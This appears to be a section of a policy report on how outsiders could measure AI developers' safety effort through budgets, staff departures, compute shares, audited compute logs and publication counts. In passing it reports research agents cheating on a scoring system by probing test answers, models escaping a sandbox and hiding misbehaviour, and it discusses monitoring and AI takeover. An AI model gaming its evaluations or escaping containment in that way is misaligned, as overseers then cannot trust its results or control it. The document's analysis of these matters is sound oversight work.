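Headcount also becomes less informative as AI agents take over research. If Larch reached OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human one, its 1,500 researchers would have the equivalent of 4,650 agents working beside them. Spread evenly, the agents would leave safety's share of the labour at 6.7 percent. If Larch put them all on making models more capable, the share would be 1.6 percent, and if it put them all on safety, 77 percent. The safety headcount would be 100 in all three cases. (An agent's workday isn't worth the same as a person's, but no plausible exchange rate would rescue the headcount.)

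A change in headcount is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may need fewer researchers as AI does more, but note that people could become more valuable until automation is complete, because AI makes them more productive and some steps still depend on them. A safety team that shrinks from 30 people to 16 might be losing influence, or it might have handed its routine experiments to AI agents. In either case, fewer people can check the agents' work.

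AI agents may speed up capability work more than safety work. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure, particularly if models try to hide misbehaviour. They recommend surveying staff to compare how much AI speeds up safety teams and other teams. As agents take on more of the work, safety's share of the budget is a better measure than its share of headcount because it includes spending on agents. But most of that spending is on computing power, so the company has to work out which agents were doing safety research.

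### Departures and refused requests

Some staffing evidence is difficult to fake. A company can easily rename a team, but it has much less control over whether its safety researchers resign and publicly explain why. Researchers who do this give up salary and influence, and they know things that outsiders don't. When Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly in February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that xAI lost Jimmy Ba, the cofounder in charge of research and safety, in the same month.

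People change jobs for many reasons, so departures have to be compared with ordinary turnover. If a fifth of researchers leave in a normal year, a team of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, and the chance of losing 14 or more, as OpenAI did by Kokotajlo's count, would be about one in 100,000. This assumes that people decide independently, which is surely wrong when their leaders quit and the company breaks up their team. Still, something other than normal turnover was happening, even if Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

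Departures can also come before the harm. In early December 2025, three senior xAI staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that between 29 December and 8 January Grok generated 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The size of xAI's safety team would have been a warning as well, but the *Post* reported it only afterwards, when the company was already recruiting. A comparison of headcounts before and after the scandal would therefore have shown an improvement.

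This is one case, and people remember it because the harm followed. The 2024 departures from OpenAI came two years before its models broke out of their sandbox, and that gap is too long to treat the departures as a warning of that event.

Refused requests might be better evidence than departures, because they show what safety staff thought they needed and what managers chose instead. The warnings at X also came before the scandal. But outsiders usually learn of a refusal only through a leak or a lawsuit, and an ambitious research team always asks for more chips than it gets. If a regulator started counting refusals, managers could discourage staff from making requests.

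Companies can cite decisions that cost them money as evidence of safety effort. In October 2026 the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, partly for spending heavily on computing power to accelerate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei replied by listing things the company had done for safety at commercial cost, such as delaying its Mythos model and declining to sell to companies based in China. The list did not include a safety budget or headcount.

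A budget would leave out much of this anyway. If Larch postpones a model for safety reasons and loses $300 million in sales, the delay costs more than its safety researchers do all year, but it appears in the accounts only as lower revenue. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's decisions were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them, so an outsider would still have to work out which decisions it made for safety.

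## Compute shares

A compute share is the fraction of a developer's computing power that goes to a stated purpose over a stated period. It avoids some of the problems with budgets and headcounts, because salaries don't affect it and it includes the work of AI agents, which run on the same chips. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can count chips and measure how heavily they are used, but it is harder to find out what they are used for. The best-known compute pledge had a more basic problem, because OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the promised share.

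### OpenAI's 20 percent

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20 percent. The team got a much smaller amount in OpenAI's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that come up between budget rounds.

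Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike had written in his resignation posts that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported his account. They said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in a 2026 *New Yorker* article on Altman, reportedly put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power.

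It's still hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

OpenAI also changed its account of what the computing power was for. In 2024, it described to US senators a commitment of at least 20 percent "to AI safety over a multi-year period", whereas the 2023 commitment had specified four years. It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. OpenAI did say in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, but the purpose it gave then was controlling superhuman AI, which is much narrower than AI safety. A filter for today's chatbot could count towards the commitment it described to the senators, but hardly towards the one it made in 2023.

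The arithmetic allows an even wider range of interpretations than the wording. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equalled one year's use, C, and its use then tripled every year. Over four years it would use C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C. The table compares three ways of reading the pledge.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Amount owed | Share of four years' use |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of C in total, or 5 percent of C a year | 0.2C | 0.5% |
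| A fifth of C in each of the four years | 0.8C | 2% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 8C | 20% |

The words "secured to date" exclude the third reading, although many people understood the pledge that way. On the first reading, OpenAI could give the work nothing for three years and then keep its promise with less than 1 percent of the fourth year's computing power. A team that received a steady 1 percent of everything would end up with 0.4C, twice what OpenAI owed. So if the *New Yorker* figure is right, the team's share was tiny, yet OpenAI could have kept its pledge by continuing at the same rate. (In the first year alone, 1 to 2 percent would have delivered at most a tenth of the total.)

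These results depend on the invented growth rate and on what "secured" means. AI companies sign contracts for chips years before they use them. If OpenAI's contracts in 2023 had already covered 40C, a fifth would have been 8C. A fixed past amount is useful for measuring last year's effort, but a pledge based on one becomes easier for a company to keep every year as its total compute grows. OpenAI could have avoided this argument by pledging a number of GPU-hours by certain dates and saying which work would count.

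### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than a pledge and published an estimate of the share of compute it used for safety. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Safety work used an estimated 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

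The 6 percent is a share of research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research used 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power that week, safety used about 4 percent of the total. Anyone comparing Anthropic with a company that reports safety's share of total computing would need to make this conversion, but Anthropic's accounts don't include research's share of the total.

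A single week's figure can also mislead because AI companies can reallocate computing power quickly. Suppose a developer's research uses 100 units of computing power, with 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. When the run ends and the developer uses those 40 units to serve customers instead, safety's share of research rises from 6 to 10 percent, although nobody has done any more safety work. OpenAI moved chips between models almost as abruptly in August. Anthropic also chose which week to report, and fifty consecutive weekly figures would be far more convincing than one.

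The records were rough even for that week. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic told investors it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor checking the 6 percent would need records that the company hasn't needed to keep. That could change, because Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor measures such as this one, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

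According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic warned that the share doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. The warning is fair, since a researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, or working out why a test is misleading, may use hardly any computing power.

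The argument that safety research needs little compute would be more convincing if safety researchers had all the chips they wanted. OpenAI's superalignment team had a small share and kept asking for more. If Anthropic published the safety teams' requests for chips that it turned down, readers could tell whether the 6 percent share was low because the work needed little compute or because other projects came first.

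### Whether monitoring counts

In response to the events of summer 2026, OpenAI introduced new safety monitoring. The company says this adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, August 2026).

Larch, the hypothetical developer whose accounts gave ten different safety budgets, spends $4 billion a year on research computing, of which $140 million (3.5 percent) goes to safety research. If it monitored all of its research at OpenAI's rate, it would spend another $800 million. Its safety share would rise to 19.6 percent if it counted the monitors as safety, but fall to 2.9 percent if it counted only safety research, because the monitors would increase the total. Either way, Larch would be more careful but would do no more safety research than before.

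There is a good case for counting the monitors. They are expensive, they can stop harm now, and a developer with no interest in safety would probably run far fewer. It might still run some, because catching agents that cheat on their tasks also prevents wasted experiments.

But the compute used for monitoring grows with the work being monitored. If Larch doubled its capability research, its monitoring compute would nearly double too, and it could present the increase as extra safety effort. If its engineers instead found a way to run equally good monitors with half the compute, the share that includes monitoring would drop from 19.6 to 12.3 percent. Monitoring also does little to show how to control models that are smarter than the people and programs watching them, which is the problem the superalignment team was supposed to study.

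The simplest solution is to report monitoring separately. OpenAI's announcement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* already does something like this, listing alignment research and expanded monitoring of models' written reasoning under different headings. A law that required only a single "safety share" would encourage companies to combine them again.

### Logging every workload

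*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for producing such figures. It proposes that companies slow AI progress by moving chips from capability research to customers and safety. To let outsiders check that the chips have moved, a company would produce a verified compute allocation disclosure as follows.

First, the company logs everything its chips do. Each entry records the GPU-hours, chip type, time, and person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code and data, which agent started the job, and any further jobs it started. For a customer's request, the log records which model answered and whether the company later used the conversation for training. For a monitoring job, the log links to the work being monitored.

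Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI models and human reviewers classify each job as capability work or not. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines, broken equipment and new racks not yet in use. Otherwise it could hide an experiment on chips it reported as idle.

The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimated error rate. It adds short descriptions of, say, 30 projects from outside capability research, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen would put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and later in financial filings or another channel with real penalties for false statements. Finally, an independent auditor verifies the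 disclosure.

Their two example disclosures show an AI company before and after it reallocates its chips:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

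Research with little effect on capability, which includes safety research, starts at 4 of 68 units of research compute, or about 6 percent, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. Afterwards it is 11 of 30, or 37 percent. Capability research shrank so much that this share rose sixfold even though the computing power behind it less than tripled. A reader who saw only the 37 percent would overestimate how much safety research had grown, and might not notice that most of the freed chips went to customers, which was a much larger change.

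In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put stronger policies in place. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

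The random sample is one of the plan's better features. If 10 percent of the computing power outside capability research was really used for capability work, 30 random picks would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time. If the share was 2 percent, a single disclosure would miss such work more often than not, but a year of fortnightly disclosures would almost certainly include an example. Readers would still have to recognise the capability work from a short description written by the company.

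Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs some form of verified reporting on how companies allocate their compute. For example, if a government told companies to wait three months before using a new model for their own research, a company could break the rule by running the model on unmonitored chips. Rules about people, models and agents therefore tend to depend on an accurate account of how companies use their chips.

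### How a company could beat the log

Dean and Larsen worry about executives who lie and employees who hide projects from their bosses, but they focus especially on two methods that don't require anyone to lie outright. One is to use computing power outside the company. Larch could pay a start-up to run capability experiments on the start-up's own chips, then buy the results, and every entry in Larch's log would be correct. The other is to misclassify capability work, which may only require people to take a generous view of their own project's purpose. Dean and Larsen would make companies state explicitly that they are doing neither, so that executives who ignored either practice would be taking a legal risk.

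Many business customers have contracts that forbid the AI company from keeping their conversations, so the log would contain only the number of words in them. An auditor would therefore have trouble telling whether a large "customer" was really a research team.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme would fail against companies trying hard to beat it. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then, but this is a forecast for a system that nobody had yet built. If it means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reported 20 percent for capability work might really be using 26 percent. That would be a serious violation of a cap, but a regulator could still tell this company from one using 66 percent.

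The same error would swamp the safety figure. A company that reported 4 percent for research with little effect on capability might be doing none at all. So an audit that is accurate enough to show whether a company has slowed down could still be useless for showing whether it has met a small safety quota. (If the error is 6 percent of each reported figure, the 4 percent would be accurate to within a quarter of a point, and this problem disappears.)

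### Doubtful work counts as capability work

These shares depend on how work is classified. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) develop a definition along these lines in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that experts could apply without much disagreement, and under which cutting capability work would slow AI progress even if companies redescribed their projects to get around it.

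They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capability work, would do all this. They reject it because companies would have no way to use their remaining chips to improve safety, and because it would also count serving outside customers, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. So they exempt some activities, including narrow safety work and narrow product development, but say regulators could drop either exemption if it proved too hard to apply.

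In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capability work than classify a real capability project as something else, which they consider a much bigger mistake. They also don't much mind how the definition treats work that needs few chips, since such work can't use much of the total compute.

This rule is sensible for a cap on capability work, but it has a large drawback as a measure of safety effort. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research computing: 80 for pure capability work, 4 for narrow safety work, and 16 for projects that do both, such as training agents to admit when they have failed at a task. Its safety share is 20 percent under a generous definition and would be 4 percent under Westover and Sheffield's. The stricter figure is more trustworthy because it is harder for the developer to inflate. But it is a minimum, and two companies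 with the same minimum could be doing very different amounts of safety work.

The rule would also affect companies' choice of research. With a tight cap on capability work, the 16 units of mixed projects would compete with the 80 units of pure capability research for the same allowance, and managers might well cut the mixed projects first. Companies would have a reason to favour safety research with no commercial use. Some of that research is valuable, but so is research on improving the honesty of models that people use.

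### Making safety work public

The AI Futures Project suggested another approach in August 2026. It would require a minimum share of computing power to go to transparent safety research, meaning research that outsiders can see. Developers would gain less from disguising capability projects as safety research, so the approach wouldn't rely on an official to spot every disguised project. If Larch labelled a new training method as safety research, it would have to show the method to its rivals and would lose most of the advantage it hoped to gain. In the relabelling model described earlier, transparency raises the cost of each relabelled unit.

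A company can also do mixed research under this rule without being punished. If a discovery makes models both safer and more capable, everyone gets access to it. Regulators would have less need to determine the company's motives.

The incentive is weaker for work that rivals can't use or don't want. Larch could fill its quota with large, uninteresting experiments and share them freely because they contained nothing worth copying. It might also describe a project so vaguely that other companies couldn't reproduce it. Some real safety research is dangerous to release, such as a list of methods that reliably get past a model's filters. A regulator could let companies show that work only to an auditor, but then a company that wanted to hide a capability project would try to have it classed as confidential.

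Transparency doesn't stop capability from spilling over either. It removes one company's private advantage by giving the discovery to its competitors, which could speed up the whole industry. This doesn't matter much for judging how hard Larch is trying, but it matters more if the rule is meant to gain time.

### From computing power to lower risk

Gan built a model to estimate what a larger safety share would achieve. It covers one company from when AI can take over its coding to when AI outperforms the top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company's computing power doubles every six months. The company devotes 50 percent of this computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI in this period. The figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project,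 and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger by e^(−S). With a safety share s, the stock grows each month by 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)]. At the baseline share of 5 percent, the bracket equals 1, so S reaches about 1.03 after a year. The danger at any given level of capability is then 36 percent of what it would have been without the knowledge.

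Half of that learning comes from studying the models the company has deployed, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half, which does need it, has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent, almost three times the baseline, makes knowledge grow only 36 percent faster. After a year, the danger is then 25 percent of its unprotected level instead of 36 percent.

In Gan's main comparison, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months, and capability research keeps its 50 percent share of computing. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the company uses more of the safety computing early, the probability falls to 51 percent. Capability advances on the same dates in all three cases, so all of the improvement comes from the extra safety knowledge. If the starting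 probability is 25 percent, the early schedule reduces it to 14 percent.

Early safety work helps more because it protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. One simple plan devotes 26 percent to safety for about the first twelve months and 5 percent for the last six, which lowers the probability to 52 percent. An auditor who arrived in the fifteenth month would find a safety share of 5 percent, the same as at a company that had never increased it. This is another reason to be careful with a figure for a single week.

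The 75-to-51 result depends heavily on how readily computing power turns into knowledge, which nobody has measured. Gan obtained the 0.086 by assuming that a twelve-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The table shows the results under other assumptions if the company raises its safety share from 5 percent to a constant 14.5 percent.

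| Assumption about safety research | Risk at 5% | Risk at 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Also depends on the amount of computing power | 59.2% | 35.2% |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumed, nearly tripling its share reduces the risk by about one percentage point. An outsider would see the same compute share in every row of the right-hand column, while the probability of catastrophe ranged from 35 to 97 percent. Gan describes these numbers as results of a conditional scenario, not estimates of the real risk. But they show that a compute share can't be converted into a level of safety without independent evidence of what the research achieves.

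The last row covers capability spillover, the part of safety research that also makes models more capable. Gan assumes that each unit of safety computing advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. At the higher safety share, this speeds up capability research by about 2 percent, which leaves slightly less time to learn and raises the risk by 0.6 points. Customers also get better models sooner, so they lose less than the 11.5 percent the regulator would accept. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use the difference for more safety research and reduce the risk to about 53 percent. In this model, spillover hardly weakens the case for a larger safety share, but a regulator who doesn't know about it will choose a share that is too small.

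Where the extra chips should come from depends on the company. Taking them from customers is cheaper in Gan's baseline, but some should come from capability research once it uses more than about 64 percent of computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That share includes free users and internal use as well as research, so it suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic's capability research exceeds the 64 percent threshold.

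Relabelling would do much more damage than spillover. Gan assumes that the regulator knows the true allocation and that all safety computing produces safety knowledge, even if some of it also advances capability. Suppose a company reported using 14.8 percent of its computing for safety, but used only 5 percent for real safety research and the rest for capability. Its customers would give up just as much as in Gan's example, but the risk would be slightly above 75 percent, because capability would advance sooner and safety researchers would have less time to prepare.

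## Published safety research

Outsiders can start to assess what a developer's safety researchers have achieved by reading what they publish. Anyone can count papers and blog posts without the company's permission, which isn't true of chips or salaries. The usual method is to collect everything a developer has published, decide which items are about safety, and calculate their share of the total or the trend in that share.

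### Three companies, 378 publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) applied this method to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Gemini language model estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Items rated as probably about safety counted as safety research, and a regression estimated how each company's share of safety research changed over time.

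Contrary to the companies' reputations, Anthropic's safety share fell, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The study concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank it and OpenAI equally.

The trends are weak evidence about effort, though. The 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. The study warns that a paper in an index isn't comparable to a post on a company's front page, and that its biggest fault is counting every item equally, whether a two-year project or a short post. It also left out a separate blog where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment reports. If safety researchers moved their reports there while product teams kept writing for the main site, the measured share would fall without any change in the research.

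The denominator is an even bigger problem. Companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals would copy it. DeepMind's total also includes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini models. The share therefore compares a company's safety papers only with the other research it is willing to publish.

Deciding which publications count as safety research is no easier than deciding which spending does. In May 2026, Anthropic listed 221 posts by seven research teams, and the share that counts as safety research depends on which teams are included. The Alignment team alone wrote 51 posts, or 23 percent. Adding Interpretability, which studies how models work internally, raises the share to 39 percent. Adding the Frontier Red Team, which tests what models can do, raises it to 56 percent, and adding Societal Impacts raises it to 67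 percent.

The study describes the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies, as a much better version of its own measure. Anthropic came first in the July edition with a C+, and OpenAI and DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Which risks the papers cover

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help sort the papers by topic, based on titles and abstracts. When several institutions worked on a paper, each got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

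By this count, safety papers made up 16 percent of the companies' research on generative AI and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. Only about 4 percent of their generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) dealt with what Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None covered people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them.

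The 4 percent figure comes from a keyword search, which misses papers that use other words. The list of areas also reflects a view about which risks matter. Strauss and colleagues think companies focus too much on speculative catastrophes, but a reader who worries mainly about losing control of AI might welcome the same figures.

Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, which is a more useful finding for judging developers. A filter that stops a would-be poisoner from getting an answer may protect the public more than anything else a developer does, but it would hardly affect a count of papers.

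Counting citations instead of papers gives more weight to influential work, but a single paper can dominate the total. Strauss and colleagues found that their data apparently lacked an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. All of OpenAI's generative AI research had 17,709 citations in their data, so including that paper would have raised the total by almost three quarters.

### Better scores without safety work

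Many safety papers report that a model did better on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether such gains required any safety work. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the weighted combination of twelve knowledge and reasoning tests that best captured the differences between models. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are exactly reversed. In every row of the table, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

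| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
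| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

Capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so the first three benchmarks behaved much like additional capability tests. A developer could raise its score on them just by training a larger model and then present the improvement as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks, so a developer has to do extra work to stop its score from falling as its models become more capable.

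A highly correlated benchmark can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, whatever caused the improvement. But the score is poor evidence of the developer's safety effort.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 60 percent of the time when it claims to be 60 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. A model that is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 percent sure and right 90 percent of the time. But their second terms are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the more accurate model gets a much better (lower) Brier score. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation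 between Brier scores and accuracy in language models, but only a 20.1 percent correlation between calibration error alone and accuracy.

Later studies found similar problems in newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on several kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and bias, followed capability more closely than they followed other benchmarks of the same kind. For example, accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test a company reports, tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. A typical BBQ question mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

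Benchmarks that share a name can also rank models differently. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared tests of AI agents' safety. Among 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks and, on a second test, the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless. On the second test's headline metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. A developer that can choose which benchmark to report therefore has a good chance of finding one that makes its model look safe.

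Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent test only for risks that researchers had already defined. A developer could report steady progress on all those benchmarks while its models became harmful in a new way that the benchmarks don't test for.

### Ways to improve the record

If Larch, the hypothetical developer, publishes 40 papers a year and 10 are on safety, safety's share is 25 percent. Splitting each safety paper into three would raise that share to 50 percent (30 of 60), and so would withholding 20 of the other papers (10 of 20). So a company that becomes more secretive about capability research will look more committed to safety. This could easily happen unintentionally, and Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind.

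Larch could also choose easy topics. Its researchers might publish a dozen small variations on a known jailbreak in the time it takes to investigate whether a model is hiding its intentions, and that investigation might produce nothing.

Relabeling capability work as safety research is even easier. Ren and colleagues observe that people tend to treat whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher releases as safety research. They also blame public relations and grant applications, since researchers who want safety money have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety research.

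The most harmful method is to withhold bad results. If Larch tests a useless safeguard in 20 experiments, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to show that the safeguard works. If Larch publishes only that experiment, outsiders will see a sound paper with a significant result and no sign of the other 19 experiments.

Outsiders have little evidence of how often AI companies withhold safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees who say that some safety research at frontier companies stays unpublished, partly because of public relations, or is embargoed for a long time, though it calls this evidence limited and anecdotal. techyes' *Former openai employees say they left because the company was too restrictive* relays a *Wired* report that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release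 work on the economic downsides of AI. Tom Cunningham, a researcher who left, wrote of a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. His subject was economics, but a company has at least as much reason to hold back a study showing that its safeguards fail.

A company can also have innocent reasons for not publishing its safety research. Writing up a result takes time, and details of a working attack could help criminals. If a company publishes its test questions, they may end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test.

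### When AI agents do the research

Anthropic's experiment on automated safety research, mentioned earlier, shows how quickly AI agents could make paper counts meaningless. The Institute for Progress gives figures of 97 percent for the agents and 23 percent for the human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that these are shares of a performance gap.

The agents were trying to find the best way for a weak model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent with correct answers, a score of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6 percent of the time, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4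 percent.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after working for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit answers for scoring without limit.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that the gain carried over only in part. The agents had developed their methods on a task of judging chat responses. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another did well on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their set-up was the reason, but note that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they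 work with.

Some agents also cheated, for example by changing the answer to a single test question and working out the correct answer from whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents produced 1,601 methods and wrote a short paper on each, with at least five references. That is more than four times the 383 papers that Strauss and colleagues found from five companies over five years. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used the same basic technique, so counting papers would greatly overstate how many ideas the agents had.

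On all ten problems, the best of these methods improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 human researchers, although the humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

Generating methods in bulk makes it easy to mistake luck for progress. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average. The hidden test reduces this problem. Their check for lost capability could not detect drops smaller than about 11 points. The models also got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, so some of the safety gains may have made the models less useful.

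Chen and colleagues made each agent write its paper before training the model, then froze the text so that the agent couldn't revise it to fit the result. Wen and colleagues note that agents record every failed experiment by default, whereas human researchers usually publish only their successes. A developer that released complete records of this kind would find it much harder to report one successful experiment and hide the 19 that failed.

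### Replication and adoption

The best argument for publication is that outsiders can check the work and use it. Desai and colleagues could show what was wrong with BBQ accuracy because the questions were public. A filter that Larch keeps to itself protects only people who might be harmed through Larch's models, whereas one it publishes can protect rivals' models too. (Transparency is also central to the AI Futures Project's proposed compute floor, as a deterrent to relabelling.)

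A rule that rewarded publication would penalise companies for withholding work that is too dangerous to release, and researchers might neglect product safeguards in order to write papers. Companies could instead share sensitive results privately, and a comment on *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests they could do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Rivals could then use the work, but the public still couldn't judge it, much as it can't judge the passages a company redacts from an outside assessment.

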